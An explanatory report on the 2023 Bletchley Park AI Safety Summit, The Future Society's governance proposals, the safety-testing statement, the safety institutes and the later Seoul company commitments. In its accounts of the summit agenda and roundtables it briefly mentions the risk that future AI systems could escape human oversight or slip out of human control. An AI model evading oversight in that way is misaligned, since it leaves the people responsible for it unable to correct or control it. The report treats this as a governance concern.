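# Samuel Curtis and The Future Society on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

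## What was agreed at Bletchley Park, and who took part?

Samuel Curtis is an AI governance researcher who worked as an associate at The Future Society (TFS), according to a Federation of American Scientists profile page, *Associate, AI Governance, The Future Society*. TFS is a nonprofit think tank in the United States and Europe. On its page on the job board Impactpool, *TFS*, it says it has focused on advanced AI systems since 2023. In November of that year, the United Kingdom held the first international AI Safety Summit, which was about the same systems. TFS was not on the list of confirmed guests, so its view of the summit is that of an outside specialist.

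The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate outside London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had made the case for it a week earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), arguing that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety and that governments lacked the shared understanding of the risks they needed to tackle them together. National ambition was also a motive. That summer, according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak’s AI safety summit*, Sunak had spoken of making the UK the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". But in the speech before the summit, he said the UK would not rush to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

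The UK government built the meeting around "frontier AI". Its introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that mostly meant the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, the examples in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. The models covered by this definition change as the technology advances, and they don't have to be dangerous. *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, by the law firm Bristows, traces much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations had reserved the term for foundation models (large models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to pose severe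 risks to public safety.

Officials focused the agenda on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help mount a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with human values and intentions. The agenda could also cover a few narrow systems, built for a single task, whose abilities might be just as harmful.

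After an opening plenary on 1 November, the first day, delegates split into eight roundtables, listed in the UK government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. Ministers sat with company staff, academics and campaigners in these sessions, which were closed to the press. The chairs' conclusions, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), are more measured than the publicity around the event. The misuse group found that the best models of the time made attacks "slightly easier" for unsophisticated actors. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody knew whether future ones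 could escape human oversight and there was too little evidence to rule it out.

The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed who was due to attend Sunak's two smaller sessions on 2 November. The first was for a small group of governments and international bodies, including the US, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The second added leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, along with some academics and civil society groups. Other ministers met at the same time under the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

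### The Bletchley Declaration

On the summit's first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on its best-known product, a short statement titled *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It opens with the benefits of AI. The governments then say that AI is already used in areas of everyday life, including housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, and acknowledge that it poses significant risks there. They list fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight among the matters that need attention, mention manipulated and deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important".

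The governments then turn to frontier AI, where they see "particular safety risks". They say harm could come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems of control, when a system does not act as people meant it to. These problems arise partly, they say, because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. The governments are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

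According to the text, everyone has a part in preventing this, but developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility", especially for systems that are unusually powerful and potentially harmful. They should meet this responsibility through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments also "encourage" developers and others to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities.

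The governments set themselves two lines of work on frontier risk. The first is to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them, updated as the models improve. The second is for each government to develop policies in proportion to those risks, working with the others where that makes sense. This second line covers transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise inside government, and it expressly allows national approaches to differ. The governments also promised to support an international research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

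None of this is legally binding. The operative verbs are "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The only deadline is the next meeting, and there is no penalty and no body to check whether a country has done anything. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several participants' view that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, a collection of academics' reactions, that the Declaration's value might be "largely symbolic", a sign that leaders knew AI posed serious challenges and were ready to act.

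### Who came, and the argument over China

The UK government had planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 attended. Its list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 industry organisations, 27 governments besides the host, and seven multilateral organisations such as the UN and the OECD. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the industry group had headquarters in the United States.

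The governments were more varied. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that nine of them did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where most international discussion of AI governance had taken place. The nine were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

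The invitation to China was contentious. Western governments treated China as an adversary in cybersecurity, espionage and technology, and two weeks before the summit the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, criticised the invitation. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, who shared the stage at the opening plenary with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances.

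In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak claimed that the summit had proved wrong both those who wanted China kept out and those who predicted that no agreement with it was possible. He said every nation represented had signed the Declaration. That is nearly right, but New Zealand, which was on the list of confirmed attendees, joined only in October 2024. Many observers were also pleased. Tasioulas called China's inclusion perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, since meaningful global regulation could not happen without it. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* that the conversation would now be "truly global".

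The people Henshall interviewed for *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023) were more divided. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, heard two points of friction in Wu's speech. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and which some in the West had begun to distrust. Wu also insisted that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the chip restrictions. Drexel thought anyone who saw the two powers coming together at Bletchley was missing the larger picture. In reply, Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that a narrow common interest may be enough, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 without being on good terms.

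China's signature does not settle this dispute. The Declaration required little and let each country choose its own approach, so China gave up almost nothing by signing. China was also not among the governments named for Sunak's sessions on the second day, and Sunak credited that day's separate statement on safety testing to "like-minded governments" and AI companies.

### Present harms and company influence

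Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, civil society groups and experts called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, which Cantwell-Corn quoted at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. They wrote that the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, while AI was already harming people. Their examples were workers fired by an algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

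Several academics in the University of Oxford collection took the same side after the event. Brent Mittelstadt argued that researchers had spent a decade developing technical and policy remedies for the known harms of AI, and that a summit on frontier AI in effect ignored that work and gave governments an excuse not to regulate. Lulu Shi called the emphasis on long-term risk dangerous because it drew attention away from surveillance that already punished marginalised groups. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a related point in a London speech on the first day, which CSIS quotes. Harris suggested that for an elderly man, being thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm is existential.

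The government defended its focus on frontier risks before the summit. Officials wrote in their introduction that bias, misinformation and job losses mattered, but that the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7, national regulators and others were already dealing with them, while nobody was yet doing the same for frontier risks. At the summit, members of the fourth roundtable, on harm to society, described frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy and human rights. According to the chair's summary, participants noted that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms were "not mutually exclusive". Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, likewise reports that few delegates denied the importance of bias or lost jobs, and that they argued over what to do about them. Cuéllar was hardly a neutral witness, since he had chaired a roundtable and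 Carnegie had helped the UK with the preparations. Ciaran Martin, another of the Oxford commentators, did not believe in "killer robots" but thought the realistic alternative to this summit was no summit.

If political attention is scarce, a week the prime minister spends on frontier AI leaves less time for problems such as algorithmic firing, even if the Council of Europe is working on them. The division of labour also works only if someone deals with present harms, and Sunak was in no hurry to legislate. The Declaration partly supports both sides. It gives present harms more room than expected by the people who wrote the letter, who could not have seen it, but both of its lines of work concern frontier risk. On other issues, the governments offered recognition and a general promise to cooperate through existing forums.

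The signatories' other complaint was about power. They described a "closed door event" on systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", with the workers and communities most affected pushed to the margins. Kate Bell of the TUC said that it should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Felipe Thomaz, a marketing professor at Oxford, saw the outcome as a lobbying success for the largest AI companies, because government checks before release would keep smaller rivals out. The frontier concept came from a paper co-written by company researchers, which is consistent with that suspicion.

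Academic and civil society bodies outnumbered industry on the guest list, which makes it hard to argue from numbers alone that companies dominated the summit. Two of those bodies, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had signed the letter. The government had also supported four public events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute, and defended the small guest list as necessary for a focused discussion. There is also a practical argument for including the companies, since only they had the models and governments needed their cooperation to test them. Sunak presented such testing as a check on the firms, which he said should not be "marking their own homework".

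The guest list includes no trade union, which supports the complaint about workers. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library instead. A consultation some weeks earlier was a poor substitute for taking part. Civil society groups that did attend remained critical, and their joint statement, published by the AI Now Institute as *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, asked governments to put regulation of well-established harms first. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that future summits should involve trade unions and other communities more.

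## What have Curtis and The Future Society said about the summit?

Curtis appears to have published nothing about the Bletchley summit under his own name, and his colleagues' views are not necessarily his. His earlier work with TFS colleagues was about the pandemic. In July 2021 he and three co-authors asked developers of AI systems for use against COVID-19 to fill in a survey. In April 2022 he and Nicolas Miailhe, TFS's co-founder, wrote about the repository they were developing to classify such systems. The subject suited his training. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he earned a bachelor's degree in biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology at Whitman College, then a master's in global affairs at Tsinghua University through the Schwarzman Scholars program.

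TFS itself seems to have mentioned the summit only in passing. On 13 November 2023, eleven days after the summit closed, it issued a press release through Newswire, *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place in Washington* (2023), to announce its yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law. TFS noted that the UK had "hosted the first AI Safety Summit" in a list of the year's events, along with hearings in the US Congress, voluntary commitments by AI companies, President Biden's executive order, new Chinese rules for generative AI and the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act. It called these events "policy windows" and wrote that there was a need to act on them, but did not say whether the governments at Bletchley had done so.

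Curtis and The Future Society (TFS) have said too little about the summit to show approval or a deliberate snub. TFS was not on the guest list, and it had a conference to open four weeks later. It also responded to American and European consultations on the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which was drawing up principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. Its website lists articles on the later summits in Paris and New Delhi among its work on international coordination, but none on Bletchley.

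### The ten principles of January 2024

The best guide to what TFS wanted from governments at the time is a short essay by Miailhe and three TFS directors, Nicolas Moës, Yolanda Lannquist and Niki Iliadis. It appeared in the *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection of 29 essays that WFEO-CEIT, a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, compiled with the Shenzhen Association for Science and Technology. The editors say each essay reflects only its writers' views, but TFS lists this one among its own contributions, and four people this senior were unlikely to stray far from TFS's position.

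The essay sets out ten principles for designing the institutions that govern AI. It doesn't mention Bletchley, so the comparisons here between its principles and the Declaration are this report's own.

Curtis and The Future Society say the dangers of foundation models don't depend on what people use the models for, and can arise at any stage from design to deployment. Their examples include biased content moderation, public mental health crises, automated misuse, and threats to biological, cyber and national security. They add that failures could be catastrophic or even existential. The governments used no word as strong as "existential" in the Declaration.

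Much of the debate over Bletchley treated present harms and frontier risks as competing for attention. Moës and his co-authors listed both as possible failures of the same technology, whereas the governments at Bletchley had planned work only on frontier risk. One practical argument for TFS's approach is that a regulator who can demand evidence from a developer can ask about both bias and biological weapons during the same inspection. But tests for the two have little in common, and a regulator responsible for everything must still decide what to test first, which Moës and his co-authors do not address.

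The biggest difference from the Declaration is in who checks the models and what happens if one fails. Under the heading "Take back control", Moës and colleagues ask for independent experts to evaluate models in addition to the companies' own assessments. Regulators would then have the power "to halt or amend the development process" based on the results, so they could intervene before a model was released.

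The Declaration gives nobody the power to stop anything. The chair's statement from the summit's second day, published by the UK government (2023), goes somewhat further. It refers to testing the next generation of models before release, partly through partnerships with AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. This would bring in an outside evaluator, as TFS wanted. But an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability can only tell the company, unless a law lets someone act on the finding.

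A power to halt development also needs criteria, but the essay doesn't specify which test results would justify an order to stop, which authority would give it, or how a company could appeal. This was a serious gap in 2023, because no one understood the models well. A regulator with poor tests could stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through.

According to the essay, large technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should bear most of the liability, and their safety and compliance officers would have specific obligations too. The "particularly strong responsibility" that the Declaration assigns to developers is only a political statement and gives an injured person no legal claim. Legal liability would provide one, but its effect would depend greatly on its form. If claimants had to prove carelessness, they would struggle to do so against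 the maker of a system that even experts can't fully explain. If developers had to pay for harm regardless of fault, they would have a stronger reason to be cautious and perhaps also a reason not to release useful models. The essay doesn't choose between these rules.

Moës and his co-authors also want developers to prove with empirical evidence that their safety, ethics and security practices work. The required evidence would change as models and safety methods improved. They describe red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as an ad hoc addition that can't replace safe habits throughout an organisation. The Declaration only encourages openness about safety plans. A company that plans to make its model refuse requests for help with a pathogen could satisfy the Declaration by publishing the plan, but TFS's principle would require it to show that the model still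 refuses when skilled people try to trick it.

The two texts agree most closely on the need for expertise inside government. The essay adds that officials should acquire this knowledge independently and without undue influence from industry. It warns of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The same concern shapes its proposal for keeping rules up to date. It argues that new bodies such as a European AI Office should be able to revise the rules, with civil society watching to make sure that companies don't use the revisions to weaken them.

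Like the unions and campaigners who had written to Sunak, TFS was concerned about company influence. Independence was hard to achieve while officials still needed the companies' cooperation. A legal right to inspect models would reduce that dependence. The essay proposes regulatory powers that suggest such a right, but it doesn't mention one explicitly.

There is also some agreement on building safety into AI from the start. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* quotes the Declaration's statement that AI should be safe and "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" from design to use. The TFS authors make a similar demand and also argue that trustworthy models would open up new markets.

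### Rules across borders, and open models

The tenth principle is "interoperable global governance". Countries would keep their own laws but make them compatible, and all would move towards the strongest safety measures. The concern is regulatory arbitrage, where a company moves its work to the country with the weakest rules. The Declaration allows for national differences, which is consistent with the principle because different laws can be compatible. But it doesn't commit governments with weak rules to strengthen them.

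The essay doesn't explain how to make such a government comply either. In another essay in the WFEO-CEIT collection, Robert Trager and Fynn Heide suggest doing this through an international organisation that would audit countries instead of companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. States could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from a country in serious breach of the standards. Trager and Heide think broad agreement on a minimum set of standards is enough to begin with. After Bletchley, such an agreement is easier to imagine than a general move towards the strictest rules.

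TFS would have had more difficulty persuading China to accept its call for neutrality between technologies and distribution channels. Under this principle, a model would face the same basic scrutiny whether its developer released it for anyone to download or sold access to it online. At Bletchley, the Chinese vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, had defended open release. In the same collection, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes a "Model Law" for AI that would exempt providers of open-source AI from certain responsibilities. There is a good argument for equal scrutiny, since an openly released model can do at least as much damage as one behind a company's website, and nobody can recall it. The usual counterargument is that small developers who give their work away can't afford the checks that a large company can.

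TFS did not comment on the decision to invite China to Bletchley, but it has often worked with Chinese institutions and researchers. It co-hosted a US-China AI technology summit in Silicon Valley, contributed to the Shenzhen collection, and announced Yi Zeng, who had chaired a Bletchley roundtable, as a speaker at its meeting in Washington.

### The fifth Athens Roundtable

That meeting took place at George Washington University on 30 November and 1 December 2023. TFS co-founded the Athens Roundtable in 2019 under the patronage of the Greek presidency. The co-hosts of the fifth edition included the OECD, UNESCO, the World Bank and the digital rights group Homo Digitalis.

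The Athens Roundtable had a much more open format than the Bletchley summit. Anyone could register and there was no limit on online places, according to *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law* (2023), a notice from IISTP, the university institute that co-hosted the event. The organisers wanted to discuss the governance of generative AI and foundation models from development to deployment, including safety assessments, security and regulation. They also wanted to examine how countries could coordinate under geopolitical and market pressure while upholding fundamental rights. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023) lists the growing power of big technology companies among the collective challenges, a subject the Bletchley Declaration leaves out.

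GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023) reports speeches but no joint conclusions. Five members of Congress took part, and they wanted legislation. Senator Amy Klobuchar promoted a bipartisan bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content meant to influence federal elections. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to protect privacy or restrain company power when social media was growing, and that "gigantic monopolies" had resulted.

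Blumenthal's example can be read as a reply to Sunak's case against rushing to legislate, since companies may grow too powerful to regulate while lawmakers wait. Senator Brian Schatz proposed a way to address both concerns. Besides labels for AI-generated content, he wanted a federal commission to develop the regulatory structure, much as Congress had provided for radio and television in the 1930s. Lawmakers could then act early and leave the details to specialists, who could change them as the technology developed. Moës and his co-authors had something similar in mind for the European AI Office. The senators were speaking for themselves, so their proposals are not evidence of TFS's own position.

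### Red lines and incidents

In 2024 TFS published *Weaving a Safety Net*, a report on the international network of AI safety institutes that several governments had created. It covers how to structure the network and connect it with the rest of AI governance. In November 2024 TFS also proposed three possible structures in an OECD.AI article, listed on the author page of its analyst George Gor. Since TFS advised on how to organize the network, it evidently saw some value in institutions that grew out of the Bletchley period.

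Its main campaign since then has been for red lines, which are international bans on AI uses or behaviour that governments consider too dangerous. In September 2025 TFS co-presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly, according to its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026). More than 70 organisations signed the call. The seventh Athens Roundtable then brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025 to discuss how to put red lines into practice.

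The Future Society's summary of that meeting, *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026), lists the areas participants considered: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lethal autonomous weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and large-scale manipulation. Its separate report on one session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), adds loss of control and children's safety. TFS was still refusing to choose between current harms and those that more advanced systems might cause.

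The proposed way of stopping dangerous development had changed, though. In the 2024 essay, a regulator would evaluate a particular model and halt work on it if necessary. With red lines, governments would agree in advance on what no developer may do, wherever it is based. This deals better with companies that might move abroad, but it requires far more agreement between states. TFS also became more cautious about new international bodies. In its summary of the London meeting, it sees "significant value" in strengthening existing forums and gives middle powers, influential countries with less weight than the United States or China, a leading role in building agreement.

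TFS's other proposal concerns AI incidents, cases in which a system causes harm or comes close to it. TFS wants countries to report incidents in a common format, share sensitive information securely and warn one another early. Participants in London connected this with red lines, since incident reports can show that a system is approaching or crossing an agreed limit, and can also provide evidence for a limit nobody has yet thought to set. Governments would not need to foresee every danger before acting. But companies often learn of an incident first and may prefer to keep it quiet, so the proposal depends on duties to report or on people willing to expose failures. TFS has separately called for stronger protection for whistleblowers.

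In 2026 the proposals became more practical. The Future Society's *Research and Insights* page describes a May report on infrastructure across several countries that would let governments, international bodies and frontier AI companies detect and respond to incidents together. An expert workshop in February had concluded that enforceable red lines need agreed thresholds, a coalition of governments and a means of verification. TFS took up verification in September, in a memo on an international agreement to slow AI development. It argued that countries outside the US-China race could build the technology needed to enforce such an agreement.

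On 6 November 2026, TFS published five recommendations on the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Call is a broad statement backed by many governments. TFS advised those governments to start by agreeing on verifiable rules and building the means to check compliance.

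## Did the summit produce concrete commitments?

A commitment is concrete if it states who will do what by when, in terms others can check. By that standard, the Bletchley Declaration contains one, the governments' promise to meet again in 2024. The summit's other main results were a statement on safety testing, two new government institutes and a scientific report, some of which committed people to much more than others.

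### The safety testing statement

Sunak's government issued the statement on 2 November, as chair of a session between leaders and companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the European Union and ten countries as participants: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China is not listed, nor are 17 other countries that had agreed to the Declaration the day before. No Chinese companies are listed either, although Alibaba and Tencent had been on the guest list.

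The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release and in line with local law. They planned to invest in public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", to share results with countries where a model would be deployed if they could do so safely, and to develop common standards "in due course". Only the UK accepted a task with an approximate deadline. Its new AI Safety Institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

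Suppose a company on the list finished a new model in the spring of 2024. It had accepted a responsibility to devise and run safety tests, be transparent and reduce the risks it found. But the statement did not require it to give the model to any government or test it for a minimum period before release. If an outside tester found a dangerous ability, the company could still release the model without breaching the statement. The statement also did not specify what the company had to publish, so outsiders might never learn whether anyone had tested the model.

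The UK government wrote in its summary of the summit that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. This is stronger than the testing statement, which does not contain the words "state-led" and refers to "external evaluations", which could also mean tests by a private auditor. Later in the summary, the government wrote more cautiously that countries would develop state-led evaluation as their circumstances allowed, and that companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models.

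Some companies may have promised more than the statement records. The UK welcomed commitments from companies at the summit to let its institute test their models before release. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that seven leading labs made them. The chair's summary gives no dates or conditions for this access.

Sunak called the outcome a "historic agreement" in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). Some allies quoted in it were less enthusiastic. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said voluntary commitments would "not be meaningful without more accountability". The German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the new institute.

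Participants discussed tougher measures but left them for later summits. One was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, at least above a certain level of capability. Others were government testing early in a model's training and limits on how often a model could fail or surprise its users.

### The verdicts of 2023

In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, Robert Trager thought the UK had "concrete outcomes to show for it", naming the safety institutes and the scientific report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead. Trager argued that the report could play a role like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change if it produced findings faster. Another gain was the recognition that someone needs to monitor the development of models as well as their deployment. But governments had not agreed on which standards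 to make international, or on who should oversee them.

Cuéllar was more enthusiastic and called the summit a "major diplomatic breakthrough". His account centres on a commitment by 28 governments and leading companies to test advanced models before release, and wrongly includes China, Brazil, India and Indonesia among them. Those four countries agreed to the Declaration, but the testing statement names none of them. Carnegie had itself argued for a testing commitment and an international scientific panel, and had advised on the institute. The article is more persuasive on personal contacts. Many of the digital ministers at Bletchley were the first in their countries to hold such a post, and many delegates were meeting for the first time.

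Rory Bathgate took the opposite view in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Bathgate saw countries promoting themselves while claiming to cooperate. Raimondo used her opening remarks to announce an American safety institute, and the UK advertised its investment in supercomputers. Yi Zeng was still calling for a network of safety institutes after governments had agreed the Declaration, and delegates left without a firm plan for sharing safety research. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Declaration would have no real impact on regulation. Bennett found more substance in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

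Biden signed the order and the G7 published its code on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Cuéllar credited the summit with spurring other jurisdictions to act, and the approaching date may have hurried officials. But the G7 had begun its work months earlier, and neither document implemented anything agreed at Bletchley. Bathgate's complaint about the missing network was soon out of date, because governments set one up in 2024. TFS later gave advice on it.

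Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, preferred to wait before judging the summit. She said it would be a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement on AI ethics, and a failure if it left only "a few nice photos" and a toothless declaration. None of the three summits since then has produced a binding agreement.

### The safety institutes

At least someone could be held accountable for the UK and US institutes. Vice President Harris announced the US institute, which would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in London on 1 November. According to CSIS, its job was to turn NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk into practical tests and technical advice that federal agencies could use in writing rules. The UK institute was to do more of the research itself, with priority access to powerful computers, and publish its findings.

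The British institute originated before Bletchley. Sunak had announced it a week earlier, and it grew out of an existing government taskforce. But the UK could not get access to the companies' models on its own, and meeting their leaders at the summit probably helped. Singapore also agreed at the summit that its Infocomm Media Development Authority would work with the institute on ways to evaluate frontier models.

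The two institutes did test at least some models before release. In late 2024 they published joint evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both companies took part voluntarily.

Both institutes' remits changed in 2025. In February the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This dropped part of the promise the government had made at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, to work on "all the risks, from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now focuses on voluntary standards, national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems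 from rival countries.

### The scientific report

Every country at Bletchley welcomed the UK's plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK's technology department commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, and the participating countries were to send representatives to an advisory panel. The findings were to support the next summits, and it would be easy to check whether the report had appeared.

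Bengio's group released a draft of the report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full edition in early 2025, in time for the Paris summit. According to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, 96 experts worked on it, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Updates followed between editions, and the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out that February. The group has met Trager's condition about speed by publishing faster than the IPCC, which takes several years over each main assessment.

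Of all the results, the report owes most to Bletchley. The UK proposed it there, the governments present backed it, and later summits gave its writers deadlines. But the report summarises evidence without recommending policies, and governments can ignore it. In February 2025, Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused them of doing so, saying that experts were "sounding the alarm" and leaders would not listen.

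### The companies' promises in Seoul

The most specific promises by companies came six months after Bletchley. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) reports that 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, at what point a risk becomes intolerable and what it will do to stay below that threshold. If it couldn't reduce the risk enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the Paris summit in February 2025.

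This improved on the testing statement because it gave named companies a task and a deadline. It also had a wider reach. The original 16 included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, even though, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), China's government did not sign the separate declaration that governments made in Seoul. Its weakness was that companies would set the thresholds themselves, though they would consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

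Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and G42. Bengio's group found in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that more than half of the twelve or so frameworks dated from 2025, so the deadline may have prompted some companies to act.

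A published framework can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who inside the company is responsible, and the scores were low. Many commitments were too vague for the researchers to predict what a company would do in a given case, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. This is a serious problem for the promise not to deploy a dangerous model, because a company with a loosely worded threshold can decide that it has never reached it.

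Companies also had a mixed record on earlier voluntary promises. Bengio's group cites research in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Weight security was also one of the Seoul pledges, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Governments had not assigned anyone to track what companies had done, and civil society groups launched a tracker after the February 2025 deadline.

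The idea behind the commitments predates Bletchley. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by the time of the Seoul meeting. Seven companies published their safety policies just before Bletchley, and David Zapolsky of Amazon called the Seoul text "the culmination of a multi-year effort". The summits got competitors to accept the same terms by the same date. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had frameworks without the summits, but it is less clear that Naver or G42 would.

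Stelling and colleagues note that emerging legislation includes these documents in reporting requirements. This partly provides the legal footing that several participants at Bletchley had wanted, but it does little good if the framework a company must report on is too vague to test.

### From Paris to New Delhi

At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full summit a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit took place a few weeks late and the Paris summit about three months late. These modest commitments were mostly kept, though the purpose of the meetings changed much more than their timing.

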